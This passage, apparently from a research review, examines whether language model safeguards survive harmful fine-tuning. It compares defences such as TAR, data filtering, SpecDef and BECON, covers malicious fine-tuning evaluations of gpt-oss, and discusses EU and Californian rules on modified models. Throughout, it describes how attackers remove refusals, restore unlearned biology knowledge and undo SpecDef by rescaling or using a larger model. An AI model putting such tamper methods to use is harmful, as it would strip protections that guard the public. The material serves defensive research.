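| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% at the end | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Strongly filtered model | 40.8% | not run | not run | 47.6% at the end | 126 |

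All three defences for trained models withstood retraining at the lowest rate. At the higher rates, RMU and RepNoise lasted only 10 to 23 steps longer than an unprotected model. TAR lasted three to seven times as long as the unprotected model but still failed within 126 steps.

TAR's good result at the lowest learning rate may be largely because the run stopped early. The number of steps multiplied by the learning rate is a rough guide to how far each weight can have moved. Measured in units of the lowest rate, this product had reached 630 when TAR failed at five times that rate, and 660 when it failed at ten times. The run at the lowest rate ended at 510. A run a quarter longer might have made TAR fail there too, although the model's score had barely changed when the run ended.

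The filtered model did best, but its result is also the hardest to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that it substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas Rosati and colleagues got it past 60% in 126 steps. The learning rate can't fully explain the difference, because the rate O'Brien and colleagues used lies between the two in the last columns of the table.

Flaws in the test questions probably account for part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology set, with no knowledge of biology. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and built a second test that hides the options. The filtered model's starting score of 40.8% in the table is well above guessing, which suggests that it was already using such shortcuts. Retraining may have taught it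 to use them better, along with some real biology.

The 60% threshold is also a strange one for this model. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training their unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the public version of the test. A filtered model at 60% has therefore passed its unfiltered sibling, so the retraining must have taught it something beyond what the filter had removed, whether biology or how to take the test. The same is true of the unprotected Llama, which began at 48.2% and also had to learn before it could pass. (Tamirisa and colleagues had measured 70.5% on a close relative of that model, so the two groups presumably asked the questions in different ways.)

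The comparison with Llama is also not quite fair. The filtered model is a different, smaller network, so some of its slowness may not come from filtering. The natural control would be the unfiltered version of the same model in the same test.

Even so, the evidence doesn't show that filtering withstands 10,000 training steps in general. It withstood one kind of attack, which O'Brien and colleagues ran four times at a single learning rate, twice on all the weights and twice with adapters. A different attack did much better by at least one measure.

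In the notation used earlier, with $\tau(\theta; A)$ for the number of steps that attack $A$ needs, the table supports only statements of the form

$$R(\theta) \le \min_{A \text{ tried}} \tau(\theta; A)$$

For this threshold and this test, the minimum number of steps needed for recovery is at most 66 for the TAR model and at most 126 for the filtered model. New attacks can lower these bounds but not raise them. The counts also exclude the attacker's failed attempts. Trying all five learning rates on the TAR model to find the one that needs only 66 steps would take 844 steps. That is a small amount of training at this scale, and once someone publishes the right setting, other attackers can skip the search.

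### Knowledge and dispositions

Despite the doubts about its figures, filtering has the best record of any defence here. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) calls it "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". A plausible reason is that a field such as virology consists of a great many facts, and an attacker has to teach them to a model that has never seen them. A model trained only to refuse already knows how to comply, which is presumably why retraining it on ten examples can be enough to stop it refusing.

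Casper and colleagues draw the same distinction from the experiments so far. Filtering out text on a whole scientific or engineering field can create a durable safeguard, but filtering to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Safeguards from filtering narrower scientific topics have also failed to last, perhaps because a model can infer the missing information from related material.

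Even for knowledge, the success of data filtering depends on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective. They can't say exactly why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. Filtering may not work at all for cybersecurity, since attacking and defending a computer system take much the same knowledge.

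Filtering training data seems least suited to protecting a model's goals from retraining. If models learn malicious characters from ordinary text, as research on emergent misalignment suggests, filtering those characters out would mean removing much of fiction, history and journalism. A model that had never read about deceit would also presumably be bad at recognising it. No experiment has tested this directly, but filtering virology out of the training data is not evidence that a model's good character will survive retraining.

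## Whether resistance to retraining can be proved

The recovery costs measured so far are all upper bounds, but proving resistance would require a lower bound. In the February 2026 paper that compared defences at several learning rates, Rosati and colleagues also try to build a theory of resistance. They describe resistance in terms of convergence, meaning how many training steps an attacker needs before the loss on his harmful data is low enough.

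### Curvature and singular values

Curvature measures how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a long step overshoots the low point and may land somewhere worse. Write $\lambda$ for the highest curvature, $\theta_0$ for the released weights and $\theta_*$ for the weights the attacker is heading towards. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss once the number of steps $k$ satisfies

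$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

If the curvature rises a millionfold, this number rises a thousandfold.

Attempts to increase the distance $\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|$ have not worked, and a pretrained model usually starts close to the weights that suit a new task. Trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum is also unpromising, because such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find, and easy to escape with a little noise. Rosati and colleagues therefore concentrate on curvature.

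They link curvature to the singular values of the weight matrices. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another and stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. A matrix that triples the first number and halves the second has singular values 3 and 0.5. If $H$ is the table of all second derivatives of the loss and $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, their theorem says that

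$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; \sigma_{r}(A)\;\sigma_1(W)\;\sigma_{s}(C)\;\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of a matrix, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_s$ are any others one chooses. $A$ and $C$ stand for what the rest of the network contributes, and the cosines measure how well the stretched directions of the three matrices line up. If they are at right angles, the bound is zero and says nothing. Otherwise, raising the largest singular value of one weight matrix raises the curvature of the loss.

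The two-weight models $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ from the section on testing outputs show the effect. When they are trained towards an output of 2, the highest curvature is 1 for the balanced model and 100 for the lopsided one. The lopsided model reached the target in one step at a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.1, its output goes from 1 to 11, then to −71, then to about −2,900, while the balanced model climbs steadily towards 2. Large singular values therefore speed up training at low learning rates but make it unstable at high ones.

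Learning rates also have a practical floor, because updates that are too small have no effect. Many language models learn nothing at rates below 0.000001. If a developer can raise the curvature until even that rate overshoots, an attacker has no usable rate left.

### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Spectral Deformation (SpecDef). It multiplies the largest singular values of a few chosen layers by a large number and inserts an extra layer beside each one to cancel the change. This reparameterization keeps the model's outputs the same and is intended to make training unstable. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B takes under 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of a billion, the model's scores on five standard tests changed by at most one point.

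The table gives results at the lowest learning rate tried in each experiment, averaged over three runs. The attacker wants the model to score above 60%, either on the WMDP biology questions (for a model that had unlearned the subject) or on a test of harmful answers. The researchers count a run as broken down when the model's perplexity doubles.

| Attack | No defence | Small multiplier | Large multiplier |
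|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning biology | 62% after 120 steps | 1,000: 42%, some runs broke down | 10,000: 20%, all broke down |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 62% after 293 steps | 1,000: 67% after 33 steps, some runs broke down | 1,000,000: 4%, all broke down |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained with adapters | 61% after 580 steps | 1,000: 67% after 16 steps, some runs broke down | 10,000: 26%, all broke down |

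With a large enough multiplier, every run broke down within about 13 steps. A multiplier of 1,000 often helped the attacker, as expected from the lopsided model, and the multiplier that was enough for biology was too small for harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues find the right value by trial and call this a "certification" process, but it consists of tests and does not prove a bound.

They also tried three training methods that take curvature into account. Training with Muon, the most effective of the three, was faster than normal against a multiplier of 1,000 but broke down in every run at 100,000. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they started with a version already trained by another method to avoid nudity. After retraining, an average of 119 out of 205 images contained nudity without a defence, 62 with an earlier defence called IMMA, and none with SpecDef.

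SpecDef blocks training on any data, so it stops a customer from teaching the model school mathematics just as it stops an attacker. Rosati and colleagues also found that quantization, which they had tried as an attack, destroyed a protected model. It would presumably also spoil the model for everyone who runs compressed copies. The theory covers only gradient-based training, so it gives no protection against merging or direct editing.

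Because SpecDef blocks every kind of training, it might prevent drift in a model's goals as well as in its refusals. This is an inference from how it works, since the tests covered only biology questions, harmful answers and images.

The step formula also gives only an upper bound on the number of steps an attacker needs, so a higher bound doesn't prove that any attacker will take longer. The evidence that SpecDef slows training in practice comes from the instability argument and the experiments.

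### What an informed attacker can do

An attacker who understands this defence can undo it if he accepts a larger model. Rosati and colleagues prove that the resources he needs grow only linearly with the size of the model. They grow even more slowly with the strength of the defence, roughly as the logarithm of the multiplier.

They tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights whose refusals normally disappear within ten training steps. With every layer protected, undoing the defence required a model about 4 times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, about 6 times for a million and about 10 times for 10 million. Raising the multiplier a hundredfold therefore took no extra resources from the developer and made the model the attacker needed about 2.5 times larger. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers had the resources to attack only one protected layer.

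The theorem covers defences that slow training by raising curvature through the weight matrices. A companion theorem shows that curvature can grow without limit only through those matrices, provided that the inputs are bounded and the rest of the network doesn't magnify differences much. Rosati and colleagues make the wider claim that any method that works by maximizing the attacker's training time is open to the same attack. This claim also depends on their argument against the alternatives, which relies on earlier studies of fine-tuning. A model never trained on any virology may start a long way from the weights an attacker wants, and the theorems don't settle what happens in that case.

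Rosati and colleagues add that the extra cost would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and not a government building weapons.

### Counting the attacker's progress

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) explicitly object to earlier work that relied on the condition number, the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest. They point out that the loss can fall quickly even when an upper bound on it falls slowly. Slow training also requires small gradients.

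Their theorem bounds the attacker's progress from the side a certificate needs. When the condition number is very large, it says approximately that

$$L(\theta_t) \;\ge\; L(\theta_0) - \eta \sum_i \|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01 and the gradient's norm never exceeds 0.1, each step of the attack lowers the loss by at most 0.0001, so lowering it by 1 takes at least 10,000 steps.

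This would be a certificate if someone could guarantee small gradients all along the attacker's path. Nguyen and colleagues' defence, BECON, trains the model to have small harmful gradients close to the released weights, but the attacker soon leaves that region. The proof also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped everywhere, which is not true of a language model. Small gradients alone would be a weak defence, because Rosati and colleagues note that a flat loss lets an attacker use a higher learning rate. BECON also raises the curvature, which limits the learning rate.

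### Removing the information

Another hope is that a model cannot quickly relearn what it does not contain. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues examined this in the paper that described the scrubbed model and its rescaled copy. They measured content by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent.

They study two versions of it. One measures how much the released weights reveal about a particular harmful dataset, information that developers try to eliminate by filtering the training data. The other measures how much the model's activations for a question reveal about the correct answer, information that unlearning is meant to eliminate.

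Neither version changes when the weights are reparameterized by rescaling, because the rescaling can be reversed exactly, but training speed does change. A certificate that depends only on information must therefore guarantee the same number of steps for a model and every rescaled copy of it, so it can guarantee no more steps than the fastest copy takes to retrain.

A certificate could still be useful if even the fastest copy were slow, but an explicit example rules that out. Suppose each question is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is the same number. The model multiplies the question by a weight $a$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The developer has trained only a separate weight, on safe data for a useful task, so the weights reveal nothing about the harmful data either. Both information measures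 are therefore exactly zero.

The attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$, whose slope at $a = 0$ is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ to 1, which makes every answer correct and leaves the useful ability unchanged. A bound that depends only on information therefore can't guarantee that retraining takes more than one step if it has to cover this model.

The attack is quick because the model could already read the question, and lacked only the link from question to answer. The starting point matters too. Suppose the model multiplies the question by the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$. Both $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ give an output of zero, so both contain no information about the answer. From $(0, 1)$ the attacker succeeds in one step. From $(0, 0)$ both gradients are zero and training never starts. (A small random push to the weights would be enough to start it, so this is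 no defence.)

A behaviour can also fade while all the information about it remains. Suppose a single weight takes one training step towards a secret value of 1 or −1 and then trains on 50 safe examples whose target is 0, all at a learning rate of 0.1. The weight shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.0005 in size, so the secret hardly affects the output, but the weight's sign still reveals it. In this toy problem, an attacker needs 8 steps to reach a loss of 0.1, compared with 7 if the secret had come last. In experiments on a language model with 160 million weights, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data came later in training.

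### What this means for filtered pretraining

Filtering the training data makes the weights independent of the excluded documents almost by definition, but it doesn't remove what the model can infer from harmless chemistry and biology, or limit how fast the model learns.

The October paper tests this on two models that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance*, one pretrained on strongly filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions. They also made a rescaled copy of each. Rescaling takes one pass over some of the weights and needs no data or training. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column gives the median.

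| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look as tamper-resistant as the filtered one, without removing any data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artifact of how the weights happened to represent the model.

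The table supports a milder conclusion. On unseen questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the fast filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, though with only three runs and this much variation, the gap could be due to chance. By the paper's own principle, the comparison should be between the fastest copies of each model, but the table includes no copy of the unfiltered model rescaled to learn quickly. The attack was also short, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on scientific text. The experiment does show that a gap in recovery speed between two models can't be attributed to filtering until someone has tried rescaled copies of both.

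Rosati and colleagues don't claim that filtering is useless, since removing information can still slow an attack by raising the starting loss or changing what the model can easily learn. If the second information measure is zero for the model as released, nobody can get the answers out of those internal numbers at better than chance by any method. This supports static alignment for that knowledge, but the guarantee lapses with the next training step. The measure also requires a list of questions with correct answers, which a developer can write for biology but nobody can yet write for a system's goals.

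### Constraining the attack itself

An attacker defeated SpecDef by changing the model's training conditions, and the information measures failed because they don't account for those conditions. A certificate therefore has to bound the progress any permitted attack can make at every step, for every reachable version of the weights. Neither the model's outputs nor its information content at release can establish that bound alone. Rosati and colleagues add that measuring how readily the released model learns is also not enough, because its internal features change during training.

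Defences without proofs also depend on the attacker being limited. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts fifteen of them by the limit they assume, such as a small change to the weights or a short period of training. It tested six of them on four models, and harmfulness rose in all 72 runs as the attack continued.

Proving resistance to every possible attack would be harder still, because computer scientists can seldom prove that a task needs a lot of computation whatever method someone uses. Cryptographers deal with this by assuming that certain problems are hard and giving the honest user a secret key that the attacker lacks, but a developer who publishes ordinary weights has no secret to rely on.

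### Keeping the weights sealed

Rosati and colleagues conclude that security will require methods other than controlling convergence. They suggest hardware attestation, functional encryption, model compilation and unspecified changes to model architecture. The first three would all withhold something from the user. With hardware attestation, a chip proves to a remote party which program it is running, so a developer could send encrypted weights that only an approved program can unlock.

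Engineers have built parts of this, mainly to protect companies from having their models copied. *Amulet* (2025) keeps scrambled weights in ordinary memory and does a small part of the work in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that other software can't read. Running a model this way takes up to 4.8 times as long as running it unprotected on a graphics processor. *Amulet* proves that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals, but the October result is a reason not to treat this as proof that the model resists retraining.

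*LoREnc* (2026), which encrypts parts of a model and of its adapters, considers an attacker who tries limited fine-tuning. It claims resistance in practice but gives no formal guarantee, and it assumes the keys never leak. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) found that changing the keys more often can weaken the protection, because an attacker can compare the differently scrambled versions. It also warns that a fine-tuned model is easier to unscramble when its parent is public, because the two have similar weights.

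Physical access is the hardest problem. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that someone who can probe the hardware can read unencrypted weights from a graphics processor's memory, even when the processor has built-in protection for confidential computing. Anyone who runs a model at home has that access. Once one person extracts the weights and publishes them, the seal no longer protects them.

Purely mathematical encryption would avoid the reliance on hardware. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This hides the weights but doesn't prevent changes to them, since in principle someone can also compute a training step on encrypted numbers. Somebody with the key must then decrypt the results, so the arrangement is much like a hosted service. Functional encryption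 comes closer to what a developer would want, because each key reveals only the result of one chosen computation. The February paper proposes it as a research direction but offers no construction for a language model.

Sealing the weights would also remove much of the value of open release. Independent researchers could run the model but not study its internals, and customers could fine-tune it only in ways the sealed program allowed. A company that doesn't plan to publish its weights loses less by sealing them and gains some protection against theft.

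The architectural proposals are the least developed. The October paper raises the possibility of barriers in the loss landscape that training can't easily cross, but leaves open whether they would support a certificate. Because the attacker can read the network's weights, he could avoid any such barrier by distilling the network into one without it.

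## Which modified versions developers and regulators assess

Developers can retrain a model to be harmful before release and measure how dangerous it becomes, although they cannot yet prove that a released model resists such retraining. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning, in which the researchers tried to produce the most dangerous version of the model they could. Makers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which doesn't measure what a determined attacker could make from it.

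### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch. This description nearly defines a reachable set, with further training and added tools as the permitted modifications and a budget in dollars. To simulate the attacker, the team used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

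OpenAI first removed gpt-oss's refusals. The resulting model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. The company left out the third danger it tracks, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

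They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, using a version without refusals for the biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. They also compared the results with those of three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

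The attack raised scores a lot on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused them all, and the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. It usually matched the best open model on these tests or scored slightly higher. Its clearest lead over that model was in troubleshooting laboratory work, where the unmodified gpt-oss also led. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

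In cybersecurity, scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose only slightly after the training, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of the original model's failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

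Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### How far the result reaches

A trial attack gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a model can become within a budget, just as it gives only an upper bound on recovery cost. "Worst-case" in the paper's title therefore means the worst case that a strong team found. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the danger, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker could continue pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

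OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to pretrain gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. If removing the text weakened the model so little, putting it back may not help an attacker much. This evidence is only suggestive, and it also means that the filter didn't protect much.

The team retrained only gpt-oss, so it compared the most dangerous version it could make of its own model with other open models that nobody had strengthened. This biases the comparison in a cautious direction, since the true gap is probably smaller than the one the team measured.

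A more serious weakness is the reliance on marginal risk. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it scores at most 2 points above the best open model already available. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the best open model's score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

The 2025 comparison also can't support the release of a stronger model today. The researchers warned that year that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that AI outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse, and that open models trailed the frontier by 3 to 12 months.

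OpenAI ran the trial on a near-final checkpoint of the larger of its two gpt-oss models. The released version was slightly different, though the researchers describe its capabilities as similar. Testing the earlier checkpoint is a reasonable way to estimate the released model's capabilities, but it would be a poor way to estimate how that model responds to further training, since two models with the same capabilities can respond very differently.

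These tests measured how well a model helps a person who wants to do harm, not what goals the model has. A model could help such a person very well without having any harmful aims of its own.

### Measuring the safety gap

Few developers can spend millions of dollars attacking their own models. A cheaper test is to remove the safeguards and measure the capabilities the model already has. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, introduces software for this. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

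For biology, their measure of dangerous capability multiplies the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by the share of dangerous biology requests it answers. Suppose a large model knows 80% of the answers and complies with 5% of requests, so the product is 0.04. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the product rises to 0.76, a gap of 0.72. A small model that knows 40% of the answers and complies at the same rates before and after has a gap of 0.36. The two models would look equally safe on a test of refusals alone.

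*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The researchers removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by suppressing the internal activity linked to refusal. The gap widened with size because larger models had more knowledge and almost any model complied once its safeguards were gone.

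The measure is crude at the bottom of the scale, because a model that knows no biology but answers every question would score about 0.25 by guessing. The toolkit includes only two ways of removing safeguards and uses small datasets. Unlike OpenAI's attack, it doesn't try to teach the model anything new, so it gives a lower estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

### What developers disclose and allow

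Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, as of October, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss described tests on tampered versions. Six of the ten described at least some filtering or selection of training data for safety, though sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, staged release or tools for tracing copies. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may do such work without publishing it. In that case, outsiders can't tell which descendants the developer considered.

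In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, listed what eight leading developers protected and what they released. The models have since changed, but the list shows how many ways there were to get a modified version.

| Developer | Weights of its strongest model | Weights of other models it had published | Fine-tuning service listed |
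|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected | None listed | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |
| OpenAI | Protected | gpt-oss | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini |
| Google DeepMind | Protected | Gemma | Several Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro |
| Meta | Published | None listed | None listed |
| xAI | Protected | Grok 1 | None listed |
| DeepSeek | Published | None listed | None listed |
| Z.ai | Published | None listed | None listed |
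| Alibaba Cloud | Protected | Qwen3 models | None listed |

Seven of the eight developers had published the weights of at least one model, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of those releases. Customers can also modify some models whose weights are private. Google, for example, let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model on the list, without releasing the weights. The institute noted that Google's and Anthropic's fine-tuning services had safety measures, but this doesn't show how well those measures work against a customer who hides a trigger in the training data.

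### When European law sees a new model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

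The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of one model's lifecycle. This includes distillation, quantization and merging, before or after release. A company that trains its model for months more with reinforcement learning therefore still legally has the same model, but it must keep assessing that model's risks throughout.

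Someone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other model.

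The Commission reasons that so much extra training probably involves a lot of new data and really changes the model, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change. The limit is relative because the same fine-tuning run takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would affect models of different sizes unequally. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit.

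A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the modification. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a text that companies can sign to show compliance. Signatories run a full risk assessment before release, then lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of further training or a change in who has access. They need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. They also recognise the importance of cooperating with people who modify their models.

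The Code also lets a signatory avoid an independent outside evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatory can show this with comparable benchmark results and similar characteristics, such as architecture. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a related exception from publishing summaries of safety reports. Similarity of this kind can support a verdict about how a model behaves now, but it is weak evidence about the model's descendants. The fragile Llama model that Bakman and colleagues prepared might well have counted as similarly safe to the ordinary one.

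### A third of the computation

The threshold does not reflect the effort needed to remove safeguards. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were each trained on 550 billion tokens, so a modifier would have to train one on about 183 billion more to exceed the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on these models used 305 million tokens, about 1/600 of those 183 billion. A more ordinary attack of 500 steps and 8 million tokens would use about 1/23,000. Direct edits and merges need almost no computation, so the threshold misses them.

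A limit on added training computation can also miss gradual change. If four people successively add training worth 30% of the original computation, the final model has had more than twice the original amount, yet on a plain reading none of the four has passed the limit alone.

The threshold is arguably meant to allocate paperwork and responsibility rather than to measure safety. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports this, explaining that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. If ten training examples were enough to make someone a provider, a school that adapted a model for its pupils would have to produce technical documentation and a copyright policy, while a criminal would simply not register.

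That reply is fair for the modifier, but it leaves open who must consider the risk from the many changes below the limit. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original provider must. The Commission excuses that provider from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, so it seems to assume that the effects of smaller ones are foreseeable. This is an inference, and the guidelines do not state such a duty. If this is right, the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk should consider every descendant that others can reach with up to a third of the original training computation. For refusals, the evidence already shows that some descendant well within that budget is unsafe. The provider could meet such a duty only by assuming that the safeguards will fail and showing that the model is acceptable without them, much as OpenAI tried to do.

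The legal test is also broader than the rule of thumb. The Commission asks whether a change to the model is significant, and removing a very capable model's safeguards might count as a significant change in systemic risk, even if it took little computation. But the FAQ mentions only the one-third figure, so someone modifying a model would reasonably conclude from it that small changes don't count.

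California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from the models and their derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Above that limit, and above a cost of 10 million dollars, the fine-tuned model would have counted as a new one and the person who made it as its developer. The bill made explicit a division that the European guidelines only imply. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, concentrates on the developer's own changes. It counts later fine-tuning towards the size at which a model falls under the law, and requires a new public report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version.

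### What researchers want assessed

Casper and colleagues want standard tests for tampered models, because without them a developer can choose an attack that its safeguards happen to survive. They also want to know which attacks a test must include and which are redundant. Hosting platforms hold huge numbers of modified models and struggle to find the ones that break the platforms' rules.

Assessing descendants one by one would require knowing which models descend from which. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a family tree from the weights, but covering a whole platform this way would take millions of comparisons, and the methods don't yet handle merged models with several parents. Current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning, merging or quantization. A developer might instead use cryptography to prove how it trained a model, for example that it left out certain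 data. This would give an outside examiner assurance about the model's history that output tests can't provide. But producing such a proof for a modern language model takes far too much computation.

Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers while users run the rest, and watch how people use the model before publishing all of it. Splitting a model this way slows it down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A fine-tuning service could be another stage, and they note that a developer who wants to learn about realistic misuse would then have a reason not to restrict the training data.

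The 2026 Singapore Consensus also calls for tests in which developers deliberately retrain their own models for harm, checks that nobody can easily teach a model the dangerous knowledge it has unlearned, and safeguards that still prevent sexual deepfakes after later fine-tuning. But Bengio and colleagues don't expect these to be enough. The new edition makes society's resilience to misuse a research area of its own, with examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching vulnerable software faster. These measures work the same way whichever modified version of a model an attacker uses.
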